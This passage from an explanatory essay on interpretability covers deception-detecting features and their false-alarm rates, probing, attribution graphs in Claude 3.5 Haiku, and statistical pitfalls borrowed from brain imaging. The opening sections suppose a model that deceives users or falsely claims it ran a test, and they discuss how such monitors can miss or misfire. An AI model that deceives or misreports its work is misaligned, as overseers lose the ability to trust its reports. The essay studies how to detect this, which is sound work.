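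Hutzler's reply is useful here because the prior can change a great deal with the situation. Among transcripts in which the model has a strong motive to mislead the user, perhaps 1 in 5 is deceptive. With the same error rates, a flagged transcript would then have a 96% probability of being deceptive. But the false alarm rate may be higher in such situations, because even an honest model may have to write about secrets and conflicting interests. If the feature fires on 30% of the honest transcripts there, the probability is only 43%. The researchers therefore have to measure false alarms in the setting where they intend to use the feature.

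Independent evidence also raises the prior. Poldrack praises a study of moral judgement that used response times to support its reverse inference. The researchers had inferred from brain scans that dilemmas such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save several others engage the emotions. People also took longer to call such acts appropriate than inappropriate, while the reverse was true for less personal dilemmas. One would expect this pattern if people had to overcome an emotional reaction to approve of the personal acts. For a language model, the equivalent might be a record showing that the model never ran a test it claims to have run. If 1 in 20 transcripts with such a discrepancy is deceptive, a firing feature raises the probability of deception to 83%.

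A second deception feature adds less evidence if it tends to raise the same false alarms as the first, as two features that respond to talk of secrets will. If the two features had the same error rates and made their errors independently, the probability of deception when both fire would be 89%. If they always fire together, the probability stays at 8%.

These figures also depend on what it means for a feature to "fire" on a transcript. A feature is active or inactive at each token, and a transcript may contain thousands of tokens. Suppose a single active token is enough to flag a transcript, and the feature is wrongly active on 1 token in 100,000. If the errors are independent, it will flag about 1% of ordinary transcripts that are 1,000 tokens long, but nearly 10% of those that are 10,000 tokens long. For the longer transcripts, the probability of deception given a flag drops to about 1%.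 Requiring a higher activation or several active tokens would reduce false alarms but would also cause more misses.

A developer that cites a labelled feature as evidence about its model's state should therefore report at least the detection rate, the false-alarm rate on transcripts of the relevant kind and length, the rule for counting a transcript as flagged, and an estimate of how common the state is. The last is the hardest to obtain, since nobody knows how often a model deceives people without being caught, but a range of priors is better than none. Whether the researchers chose the feature in advance also matters, because someone who looks through thousands of active features after seeing odd behaviour will probably find one with a label that seems to explain it.

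### Information that is present but unused

Probes avoid some of these problems because researchers train them on labelled examples and can measure their detection and false-alarm rates on examples they held back. Probes have a longer history than sparse autoencoders. Barez and colleagues describe probing as flourishing between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether they could extract properties such as parts of speech, semantic roles and sentence length from a layer's activations. They very often succeeded, and some took this as evidence of what the networks were doing.

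Two papers from 2021 gave reasons for doubt, and Hu and colleagues still rely on them to separate presence from use, the first two rungs of the ladder of claims. Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data arranged so that a property such as verb tense did not help them find the answer. Probes could still recover the property from the models. A model may represent tense simply because its word vectors contained the information from the start.

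Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested use more directly, with a method called amnesic probing. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the direction it relied on from the activations, and repeated this until no linear probe could recover the property. With $w$ as the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, each step replaces an activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w.$$

They then measured how much the model's word predictions changed and compared this with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. The original probe's accuracy poorly predicted the size of the change.

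Amnesic probing is a form of ablation and has the usual weaknesses. The information may also survive in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, researchers who infer that a network computes a feature because a probe can decode it are claiming something other than what they measured. A probe's accuracy may be measured precisely and still show only that the feature is decodable. More data will not correct this error, but comparing the network with a randomised one can expose much of it.

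Whether the mismatch matters depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to flag deceptive transcripts needs an indicator with low error rates, whether or not the model uses the information. Someone who wants to explain why the model deceived a user must show that the model used it. Use can still matter to the developer, however, because if the model does not rely on the information, only a correlation in the test data links the indicator to the behaviour. Further training or a new kind of prompt could break that correlation without changing how often the model deceives people, and the monitor's published error rates would then no longer apply.

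## What an attribution graph establishes

A probe can show that information is present in a network, but an explanation of behaviour also has to show how the network gets from its input to its answer. Attribution graphs are an attempt to show this for one prompt at a time, by diagramming the estimated influences between features from input to output. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic presented the best-known version in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explained the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

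### Building the graph

Influence is hard to trace through a transformer because many of its parts are nonlinear. A neuron's response to one input depends on its other inputs, so no single number captures each input's contribution. The method avoids this problem by studying a substitute for the model in which contributions add up.

The first step is to replace the MLPs. In 2024 Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, traced circuits through transcoders, the small networks that imitate an MLP. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $a^k$ holds the activations of the features that read at layer $k$, the reconstructed MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

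$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{k\to\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\, a^{k}.$$

The reconstruction is imperfect, so the researchers measure the gap on the chosen prompt, $e^\ell = y^\ell - \hat y^\ell$, and add it back as an error term at every layer and token position. They also fix the attention weights and the divisors in layer normalisation at their values from the original model's run. On that prompt, the resulting "local replacement model" produces exactly the same output as the original. The error terms absorb whatever the transcoders miss, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, so the outputs would match exactly even if the transcoders always produced zero.

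The direct influence of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is now the source's activation times a weight:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}.$$

The weight $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all routes from $s$ to $t$ that run through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads without passing through another feature. The target is active if its total input, $h_t$, exceeds its threshold. Suppose one source has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4, another has an activation of 2 and a weight of −0.25, and an error term contributes 0.3. The two sources contribute 1.2 and −0.5, so adding the error term gives $h_t = 1.0$.

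Even a short prompt can produce millions of these edges. To prune them, the researchers ignore the signs and rescale the inputs to each node so that they sum to 1. In the example, the shares are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. If $\bar A$ is the matrix of these shares, then

$$B = \bar A + \bar A^2 + \bar A^3 + \dots = (I - \bar A)^{-1} - I$$

gives the influence of each node on every other along paths of any length. The researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, which removes roughly nine nodes in ten. Finally, they label the remaining features, with all the uncertainties of feature labels, and group by hand those that seem to do the same job on this prompt. They tried automatic grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

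### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might identify the state first or have memorised a link between the two cities. In the attribution graph, "Dallas" features excite "Texas" features, while "capital" features excite a group of features that promote the names of capitals in general. Both routes lead to features that promote "Austin". A shortcut that bypasses the Texas step operates alongside them.

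Everything so far describes the replacement model and is a hypothesis about Haiku itself. After settling the labels and groups, Lindsey and colleagues tested this hypothesis by intervening in Haiku. They set the features in one group at a time to a negative multiple of their original activations. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" and "Austin" groups but hardly affected the general capital group, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the general capital group, Haiku gave answers that were not capitals.

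They also made a graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified its "California" features. They then suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, but some needed a stronger intervention.

Some of these results were bound to occur because Lindsey and colleagues fixed the MLP outputs in advance up to a chosen layer. Any direct influence on a feature before that layer therefore had to appear as the graph predicted, so the weakening of the "Texas" features may be partly built into the procedure. Effects further along the chain are the real test, and Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence.

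The answer "Sacramento" shows that Haiku's later layers can turn features for a state into the name of its capital. Together with the suppression results, this is good evidence that Haiku uses a representation of Texas on the Dallas prompt. It does not show how much of the preference for "Austin" comes from that representation rather than from the shortcut. The interventions are unnatural, since these features never have negative activations in ordinary use. Ameisen and colleagues say that setting a feature to zero often changes the output too little, probably because their experiments capture only part of each mechanism. They also usually try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect.

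### How much the graph leaves out

Without error terms, the replacement model matches the original much less closely. For Anthropic's 18-layer research model, the replacement model with the largest transcoder (10 million features) had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with at least 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text may differ. There is no corresponding figure for Haiku, but its transcoder had a larger reconstruction error (21.7%, against 11.5% for the research model) even with 30 million features.

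Two scores measure how much influence in a graph comes from error terms. Completeness is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features or prompt tokens rather than errors. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts in the prompt. In one example graph, for a sentence ending in "telephone", completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61, so 39% of the influence on the answer started in uninterpretable error terms. The replacement score is lower because errors accumulate along a path. If errors supplied a fifth of the input to every node, completeness would be 0.80 however long the paths were, but only 64% of the influence would lead back to the prompt after two steps and 51% after three.

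The simplified diagrams that accompany the case studies leave out still more. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how well these diagrams account for the output, because the diagrams omit necessary but uninteresting features, such as those indicating that a prompt is about arithmetic. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that in related work by Samuel Marks and colleagues, the circuits small enough to interpret had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

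Each step in building a graph depends on an assumption, and the two Anthropic papers give examples of most of them failing.

| Choice | Assumption | Where it causes trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Replace MLPs with transcoder features | The dictionary contains the features that matter | Haiku refused a scrambled request for malware, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the refusal could not be traced |
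| Let one feature write to many layers | Activity that continues across layers is one step | "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforce each other in a layer-by-layer graph, but a cross-layer graph hides this |
| Freeze attention | Where the heads attend is not the main part of the explanation | In a multiple-choice question, the graph traces "B" back to option B but does not show why the model chose it |
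| Show only active features | Silent features do not matter | "Can't answer" features fall silent when Haiku recognises a name, and this silence helps to explain the answer |
| Prune weak nodes | Many small influences do not change the account | Cutting one graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered completeness from 0.87 to 0.70 |
| Label and group by hand | The members of a group do the same job | Researchers first took a feature for adding digits 6 and 9 to be a feature for any sum ending in 5 |

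On the first assumption, Lin and Liu cite an experiment in which Patrick Leask and colleagues found that about a third of the features in a large sparse autoencoder were missing from a smaller one.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is subjective. The published cases come from the successes, so they can show that a mechanism exists but not how common it is. Because the success rate is low, a graph that shows no sign of deception may have missed it, and Lindsey and colleagues think such a result should only slightly lower the estimated chance that a model is dangerous.

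### The right output by the wrong route

A replacement model could reproduce every activation and still work differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested for such differences by applying the same perturbations to the local replacement model and the original 18-layer model. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models were similar in direction (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but they diverged considerably over further layers.

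The researchers also removed features one at a time on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influences in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is encouraging for using graphs to choose experiments. But some of the agreement is built in, for the same reason as in the Dallas experiments. The researchers froze attention in the original model as well, so heads could not compensate by attending elsewhere.

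In 2026 *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the method on a small network with a known mechanism. The network has four inputs, each either 1 or −1, and computes whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is positive and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is positive. Its first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1),$$

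where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second layer combines them:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

If both conditions hold, the sum in the second layer is 2 − 1 = 1. If only one holds, it is 0. The network therefore computes the answer in two steps. But a cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Its first-layer features responded to whole combinations of inputs and produced the final answer directly. A graph based on this transcoder would show no second step, although the real network cannot produce the answer without its second-layer neuron.

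The training objective encourages such shortcuts because it penalises each active feature according to the combined length of the vectors it writes. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of $\sqrt{1+1+1+1} = 2$, whereas four separate features, each writing one of these vectors, would have a total length of 4. Once an early feature is active, having it also write to later layers therefore adds less to the penalty than activating separate features there.

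A longer account of the same study reports signs of this in real models. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later layers, while ordinary transcoders, which write only to their own layer, had similar numbers across layers. In graphs for Gemma-2-2B made with a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the positive direct contributions to the top answer came from the first two layers. With ordinary transcoders, these contributions were spread fairly evenly across layers. The comparisons are indirect because nobody knows the true circuits of either model.

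One commenter on the study argued that an unfaithful graph matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers answered that two different procedures can agree on every input, as repeated addition and long multiplication do. The toy network suggests another answer, because even on familiar inputs its graph leads to the wrong prediction that the second-layer neuron is dispensable. That error would matter to anyone who wanted to repair or disable the mechanism.

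The method tends to shorten chains of steps, which makes a missing step harder to interpret than a visible one. The Texas step in Haiku's graph appeared despite this tendency, and interventions supported it. If the graph had shown only a direct path from Dallas to Austin, that would have been weak evidence that Haiku had memorised the answer.

Matching a model's activations at every layer does not guarantee that a transcoder uses the same mechanism. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread shows that ordinary transcoders can diverge from the original mechanism even in a one-layer network that computes absolute values. This may be surprising, since two sorting programs with the same memory contents after every step are probably the same program.

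### Explaining where the model attends

Freezing attention leaves a serious gap in an attribution graph's explanation when the main problem is finding the right word earlier in the prompt. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph traces this output to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the model attended to that word.

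In July 2025 Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this. A head's attention score depends on the activations at two positions: the query position, which receives information, and the key position, which supplies it. If features $v_i$ with activations $a_i$ make up the first activation and features $u_j$ with activations $b_j$ make up the second, the score is, apart from bias and error terms,

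$$\sum_i \sum_j a_i b_j\, v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, u_j,$$

where $W_{QK}$ is a matrix fixed by the head's weights. Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. On the "Sally" prompt, important heads responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features from what these heads could read at "Sally", Haiku predicted common names for aunts instead.

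They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads to get this effect. When they froze attention in the remaining heads, fewer than half as many were enough, which suggests that other heads normally compensate. Because the extension uses sparse autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders, influences through the MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only very close to the prompt.

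Other groups have worked on the same gap. OpenMOSS, a research group, developed replacement models with interpretable attention units, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, can now generate the group's graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. But the problem is far from settled. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, a 2026 paper that presents another method for breaking down attention scores, still describes the field as lacking tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token.

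### Links, correlations and influences

Neuroscientists distinguish three kinds of connection, only one of which is the physical link that an arrow between two features suggests. Structural connectivity is a physical link, such as a bundle of nerve fibres. Functional connectivity is a correlation between the activity of two regions. Effective connectivity, as the neuroscientist Karl Friston defined it in the 1990s, is the influence of one region on another. The first two do not establish the third, because fibres may carry no signal during a given task, and two regions may be active together because a third drives both.

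All three have counterparts among transcoder features.

| Finding | In brains | Between features | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A link exists | Nerve fibres join two regions | A fixed weight joins two features | Whether the link ever carries a signal |
| Activity is correlated | Two regions tend to be active together | Two features tend to be active on the same text | Whether either affects the other |
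| One influences the other | An arrow in a model fitted to brain scans | An edge in an attribution graph | Whether the real system works like the model |

The fixed link between features is called a virtual weight. It measures how well the vectors that one feature writes match the direction that the other reads:

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{s,\ell},\; W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle,$$

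where the sum runs over the layers between the two features. Because millions of features share one residual stream, many have large virtual weights by accident. Ameisen and colleagues examined 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the very largest positive weights, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together. A map of all the weights would therefore contain many strong links that the model may never use.

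Their partial solution is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

$$V_{st}^{\mathrm{adjusted}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}.$$

Adjusting the weights for how often features are active together removes the unused links and makes many more of the top connections understandable. But it can also rank a tiny weight highly if the two features often occur together. Inhibition is a harder problem. If one feature reliably silences another, the two are never active together, so the adjusted weight is zero however strong the inhibition.

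An edge in an attribution graph is closer to effective connectivity, because it has a direction and applies to activity on an actual prompt. But it describes an influence in the replacement model, not necessarily in the original network. Dynamic causal modelling in neuroscience has a similar limitation. Neuroscientists compare several models of how brain regions influence one another and favour the one that best accounts for the scans, but if none of the models resembles the brain, the favoured one can still be misleading about those influences. Interpretability researchers have the advantage that they can test any edge in the original network, provided that the test could fail.

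### From one prompt to a general mechanism

Other teams have since built their own attribution graphs. In 2025, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduced a joint publication by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. The replications reproduced many of the original findings in smaller models. The graphs were generally sensible, though some parts were missing or uninterpretable. By then, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open software library that made generating graphs much easier.

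*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies attribution graphs to a model that accepts images, with human experts deriving the final circuit, and *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method to an image generator. These studies show that the method is practical in many systems, but they are weaker evidence that the graphs are faithful, since teams that use the same kind of transcoder may reproduce the same bias.

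The joint publication describes attribution graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it computes $x + y$. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues also plotted how features responded to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found separate pathways for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. To test this, they suppressed the features for the final 6 of 36 in 36 + 59. Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the approximate size and added 9 to 9. But suppressing the features for the final 9 of 59 gave 91, not the 92 that the same reasoning predicts. The two pathways have good support, but the account does not predict every answer.

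Even a large collection of graphs may not reveal the general pattern. Earlier work indicated that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like rotation. Attribution graphs instead show features for particular combinations of digits. The joint publication suggests that transcoders can "shatter" a geometric structure into separate pieces, because their training rewards preserving information but not geometry.

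Researchers also cannot rely on finding the same features in every graph. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The model might use several mechanisms, or one mechanism that the dictionary divides among many features. Grouping the features by hand makes the graphs look alike, but that similarity depends partly on who made the groups.

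*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) makes this step more consistent by grouping features according to how they respond to related prompts. On two circuits for naming capitals, an online account of the project reports an average completeness of about 0.83 and a replacement score of about 0.53. These scores measure how much of the graph the groups cover, so they do not show that the groups correspond to real units in the model. Sheng and Fu (2026) found in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* that whether two circuits seem alike can also depend on the extraction and comparison methods.

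Like a probe, a graph can serve as an indicator even if it does not describe the mechanism faithfully. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) looks for structural patterns in graphs that distinguish sound reasoning steps from faulty ones.

Research on planning shows what a test across many prompts might involve. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku, when writing a rhyming couplet, activated features for possible final words such as "rabbit" before starting the second line. Changing these features changed how the line ended. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Haiku does not always plan or because the transcoder lacked the right features. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, a 2026 study by Hanna and Ameisen requires that a feature represent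 the planned word before the model produces it and that the feature causally affect that word.

The same approach would suit the Dallas example. The Oakland graph had the same overall structure, and the swaps worked for several places, so the mechanism is probably not confined to one sentence. To claim that Haiku generally answers such questions by first identifying the state, researchers would need to choose new cities and wordings in advance, fix the rules for finding the state features, and report every swap that failed. They should include cities that the training text often mentions with their state capital, because the shortcut is most likely to supply the answer for those cities.

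## False positives and comparison with null models

Any of the methods described so far can produce a plausible finding when no real effect exists. Craig Bennett and colleagues gave the best-known warning of this in 2009, when they presented a brain-scan study of a single dead Atlantic salmon. They showed the fish 15 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what each person was feeling. A standard comparison of the photograph periods with rest periods marked 16 of 8,064 voxels, the small cubes into which a scan divides its volume, as significantly active. Some of them formed a cluster inside the fish's brain cavity.

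### Many tests at once

Bennett's team used a threshold of *p* < 0.001, which means that a voxel with no real response has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. With 8,064 voxels, one would expect about eight false positives. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive among $m$ tests at threshold $\alpha$ is

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^m,$$

which for the salmon is 99.97%. The team also ignored any group of fewer than three adjoining voxels, a common precaution at the time. This would have removed most false positives if the noise in each voxel were independent, but neighbouring voxels tend to share noise, so false positives come in clumps.

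The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of any false positive below 5% would require *p* < 0.000006 at each voxel in the salmon. A more lenient correction controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. When Bennett's team applied corrections of both kinds, no voxel remained significant, even at a relaxed threshold of 0.25.

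Bonferroni's correction is too strict when tests are correlated. Researchers can instead shuffle the data, for example by assigning each patient's test score to another patient's lesion, and repeat the whole analysis many times. Recording the highest value anywhere in the brain each time shows how extreme the best voxel tends to be by chance. *Corrections for multiple comparisons in voxel-based lesion-symptom mapping* (2016) argues that lesion studies need not guard against a single false voxel, because their interpretation never depends on one voxel. Interpretability claims often do depend on a single head or feature, so guarding against even one false positive suits them better. At *p* < 0.001, a dictionary of 16 million features would yield about 16,000 false positives if no feature had a real effect.

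### Selecting and measuring with the same data

Correcting for multiple tests does not make an effect size trustworthy. In 2009 Edward Vul and colleagues examined studies that reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality or emotion. Correlations that high are implausible because neither measurement is reliable enough. If repeated personality tests correlate at 0.8 and repeated scans at 0.7, even a perfect underlying relation should give an observed correlation of only $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.7} \approx 0.75$.

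Vul's team asked the researchers behind 55 such papers how they had calculated their figures. More than half had computed a correlation for every voxel and reported the average of only those above a threshold. With 16 participants, a correlation must be at least 0.74 in size to reach *p* < 0.001. Every voxel that passes will therefore show a correlation at least that large, even if the true value is 0.3 or zero.

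Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues used the terms "circular analysis" and "double dipping" for selecting a brain region and measuring its effect with the same data. In a survey of 134 brain-scan papers published in five leading journals in 2008, they found at least one such analysis in 42%. The effect may be real, and the region may pass a properly corrected test, but the measured size of the effect can still be greatly inflated. The remedy is to select the region with one half of the data and measure the effect with the other half.

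Interpretability researchers face the same temptation whenever they search for components and then report how much those components matter. Anthropic does this on a small scale when it tries several ranges of layers and reports the one with the largest effect. The reported effect may be real, but it will usually be larger than the effect of the same intervention on new prompts.

### When the correction itself is wrong

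Many brain researchers correct for false positives at the level of voxel clusters rather than single voxels, by estimating the size of the clusters that noise alone would produce. That size depends on how quickly the similarity between voxels declines with distance, and popular software assumed a mathematically convenient shape for that decline.

In 2016 Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested the standard fMRI software packages on scans of 499 healthy people at rest. They invented task timings, divided the people into random groups and ran about three million analyses. A correct method would have found a significant cluster in 5% of the analyses. The packages found one in up to 70%, with the worst results when the threshold for including a voxel in a cluster was lenient. The error rates were high because similarity between voxels declined more slowly with distance than the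 software assumed. Methods based on shuffling the data did not need this assumption and did much better. The researchers first wrote that their results called some 40,000 studies into question, but later withdrew that figure.

The resting scans served as a null model, meaning a comparison system or randomised dataset known to lack the claimed mechanism. They revealed an error that had gone undetected for years because of the theory behind the software.

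### Lesion network mapping and its fixed map

A much larger dispute over null models began in lesion research in 2026. It concerns lesion network mapping, which Aaron Boes, Michael Fox and colleagues introduced in 2015. They proposed that the scattered lesions that cause the same symptom might all be connected to one network, and designed the method to find that network. According to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, more than 200 published studies and at least seven clinical trials rely on the method.

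Nobody scans the patients' own connections. Researchers place each lesion on a standard map of functional connectivity (correlated activity) between regions in about 1,000 healthy people. They look up which regions are connected to the lesion site, repeat this for every patient, and then combine the results. Van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, showed that the whole procedure amounts to one matrix multiplication followed by a sum:

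$$\mathrm{LNM}_r = \sum_{s}\sum_{i} M_{si}\,C_{ir}.$$

Here $M_{si}$ is 1 if patient $s$ has a lesion in region $i$ and 0 otherwise (or a fraction, if the lesion covers several regions), and $C_{ir}$ is the connectivity between regions $i$ and $r$ in healthy people. $M$ differs between disorders, but $C$ is always the same.

A hypothetical brain with four regions shows why this matters. One region, the hub, has a connectivity of 0.6 with each of the other three, X, Y and Z, which have a connectivity of 0.1 with one another. One patient has a lesion in X, another in Y and a third in Z.

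| Lesion in | Hub | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Z | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Sum | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The hub scores highest even though no patient has damage there. Any other disorder whose lesions are scattered over X, Y and Z will produce the same map. If the lesions cover every region once, the map is the sum of the rows of $C$. This sum gives each region's total connectivity, or degree, and contains no information about the disorder.

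This can happen even when a study's lesions don't cover the whole brain. In simulations by van den Heuvel and colleagues, the correlation between the lesion map and the degree map exceeded 0.44 with ten scattered lesions and 0.62 with 20 to 25, a typical number for such studies. When lesions cluster in one place, the lesion map instead mainly reflects the ordinary connections of that place.

### How specific the published maps are

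Van den Heuvel noticed that a published network for psychosis looked like those for addiction and depression, and then found much the same pattern for migraine, insomnia and vertigo. The team reanalysed 102 published networks from 72 studies. The insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and parts of the frontal lobes appeared in up to 74% of them. The average absolute correlation between maps was 0.40. This is a good deal of overlap for unrelated disorders, but well short of the "nearly identical" maps that The Transmitter described.

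The comparisons with random data are more damaging. One published map was based on lesions in patients who had lost the sense of controlling their own actions. When the team randomly moved these lesions around the brain 1,000 times, the new maps had a median correlation of 0.75 with the original. With completely random locations, the median was 0.84. Scrambling the connections in $C$ while preserving each region's number of connections also left several maps largely unchanged. For maps with available lesion data, nine basic properties of $C$, such as degree and the division into large networks, explained an average of 93% of the variation.

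One statistical test used with the method checks whether each region's connectivity with the lesions differs from zero, but with 1,000 healthy people in the reference data, even a weak connection passes. When van den Heuvel and colleagues ran 50 artificial lesions through a popular program, an average of 64% of voxels exceeded the usual threshold. Another test compares the patients' lesions with a pool of lesions from other disorders. The team considers this largely redundant because a mixed pool gives approximately the degree map, so the test repeats the first one with degree instead of zero as the baseline.

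That seems too dismissive, because a departure from the degree map is what a researcher should look for. A better objection comes from their simulations, in which artificial sets of lesions that overlapped only slightly passed both tests 64% of the time, and nearly all sets passed as the overlap increased. A pass may therefore show only that the lesions are somewhat concentrated in one part of the brain.

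The team then compared 78 maps with maps from random artificial lesions. Seventy of the 78 failed to reach significance, even at a threshold of 0.05 with no correction for the 78,000 tests. In a second comparison, which shuffled the real lesions but kept the number in each large network the same, 71 of the 78 failed.

### The replies and the proposed repairs

Shan Siddiqi, who has co-authored more than 30 papers that use the method, and Michael Fox replied in February 2026 with a preprint titled "The methodological foundations of lesion network mapping remain sound". According to Askham (2026), in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, they worked with neuroimaging statisticians to reanalyse their data and test whether the findings were specific to each disorder or a product of the mathematics, and concluded that they were specific. Siddiqi mainly objected that the critics had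 left out the specificity tests he and his colleagues use to deal with the overlap. Van den Heuvel answered that no further testing can overcome the method's reliance on a single connectivity map. Fox conceded that the method's developers had never published a clear guide to the analysis, and that readers could easily miss the importance of the specificity tests.

Andrew Zalesky and Robin Cash took a different position in a comment in *Nature Neuroscience*. They recommended robust null models for future studies but also regarded the maps' resemblance to the brain's general organisation as biologically meaningful and clinically informative. Damage that affects hubs could well contribute to many disorders. But van den Heuvel and colleagues had already pointed out that the maps resemble the basic properties of whatever matrix is used as $C$, even a randomised one. The resemblance would therefore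 appear whether or not hubs played any part in the disorder, so the claim that they do needs other evidence.

Van den Heuvel and colleagues also doubt that a null model can fix the method. They argue that because only the lesions can vary, random sets of lesions produce similar maps and do not span a meaningful range of alternatives. Their finding that so few maps differ is a stronger reason for pessimism than this argument. A null model needs to show what the method returns when the lesions' locations are irrelevant, and if those results are all alike, a map that truly differs should be easier to detect.

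In May 2026, Cui, Zhu and colleagues, in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, proposed a repair similar in concept to the one Zalesky and Cash suggested. They moved each lesion to a random place, preserving its size and shape and the typical overlap between lesions, and repeated this 10,000 times. A region counts only if its connectivity with the real lesions exceeds its connectivity with the randomly placed ones. Hubs therefore need stronger connectivity with the real lesions than other regions do.

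The maps for three of the four disorders passed the test. Lesions that cause visual deficits mapped to the visual cortex and the relay that supplies it, those that cause amnesia mapped to regions including the hippocampus, and those that cause stuttering mapped to the putamen. No region passed for migraine, for 100 artificial lesions or for 100 lesions mixed from ten datasets. So the test can reject a map, and the maps that pass make anatomical sense.

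These passes do not overturn the 70 failures, since Cui and colleagues examined far fewer disorders and tested single voxels. It is also unclear how much the connectivity map contributed. Lesions that impair vision mostly lie along the visual pathway, so a plain map of their locations might have led to the same conclusion. Researchers could test whether adding connectivity to lesion location improves predictions of new patients' symptoms. Boes reports that his laboratory often finds such an improvement, but in a 2020 study of stroke patients, the method did not successfully predict their deficits.

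*Heterogeneous Negative Gray Matter Volume Deviations Converge on a Shared Depression Circuit* also used a similar null model. It randomised the locations of shrunken brain tissue while keeping the connectivity map and the rest of the procedure fixed. It rightly concludes only that the surviving regions show more convergence than random locations would produce with the same connectivity map, not that this convergence is independent of the map.

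### What random neural networks return

In interpretability, a network's architecture and input can act like the fixed matrix $C$. Both shape the results of an analysis even if the network has learned nothing from training. Researchers can check for this by replacing the trained weights with random ones.

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues used randomized classifiers to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's answer. The simplest kind takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel. The team replaced the classifier's weights with random values one layer at a time, starting from the output, and checked whether the maps changed. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method that produces sharper pictures, hardly did, even after most of the upper layers had become random. They still outlined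 the object, much as an edge detector would without using the classifier. A viewer who saw a neatly outlined bird could easily have taken it as evidence that the classifier had learned what a bird looks like.

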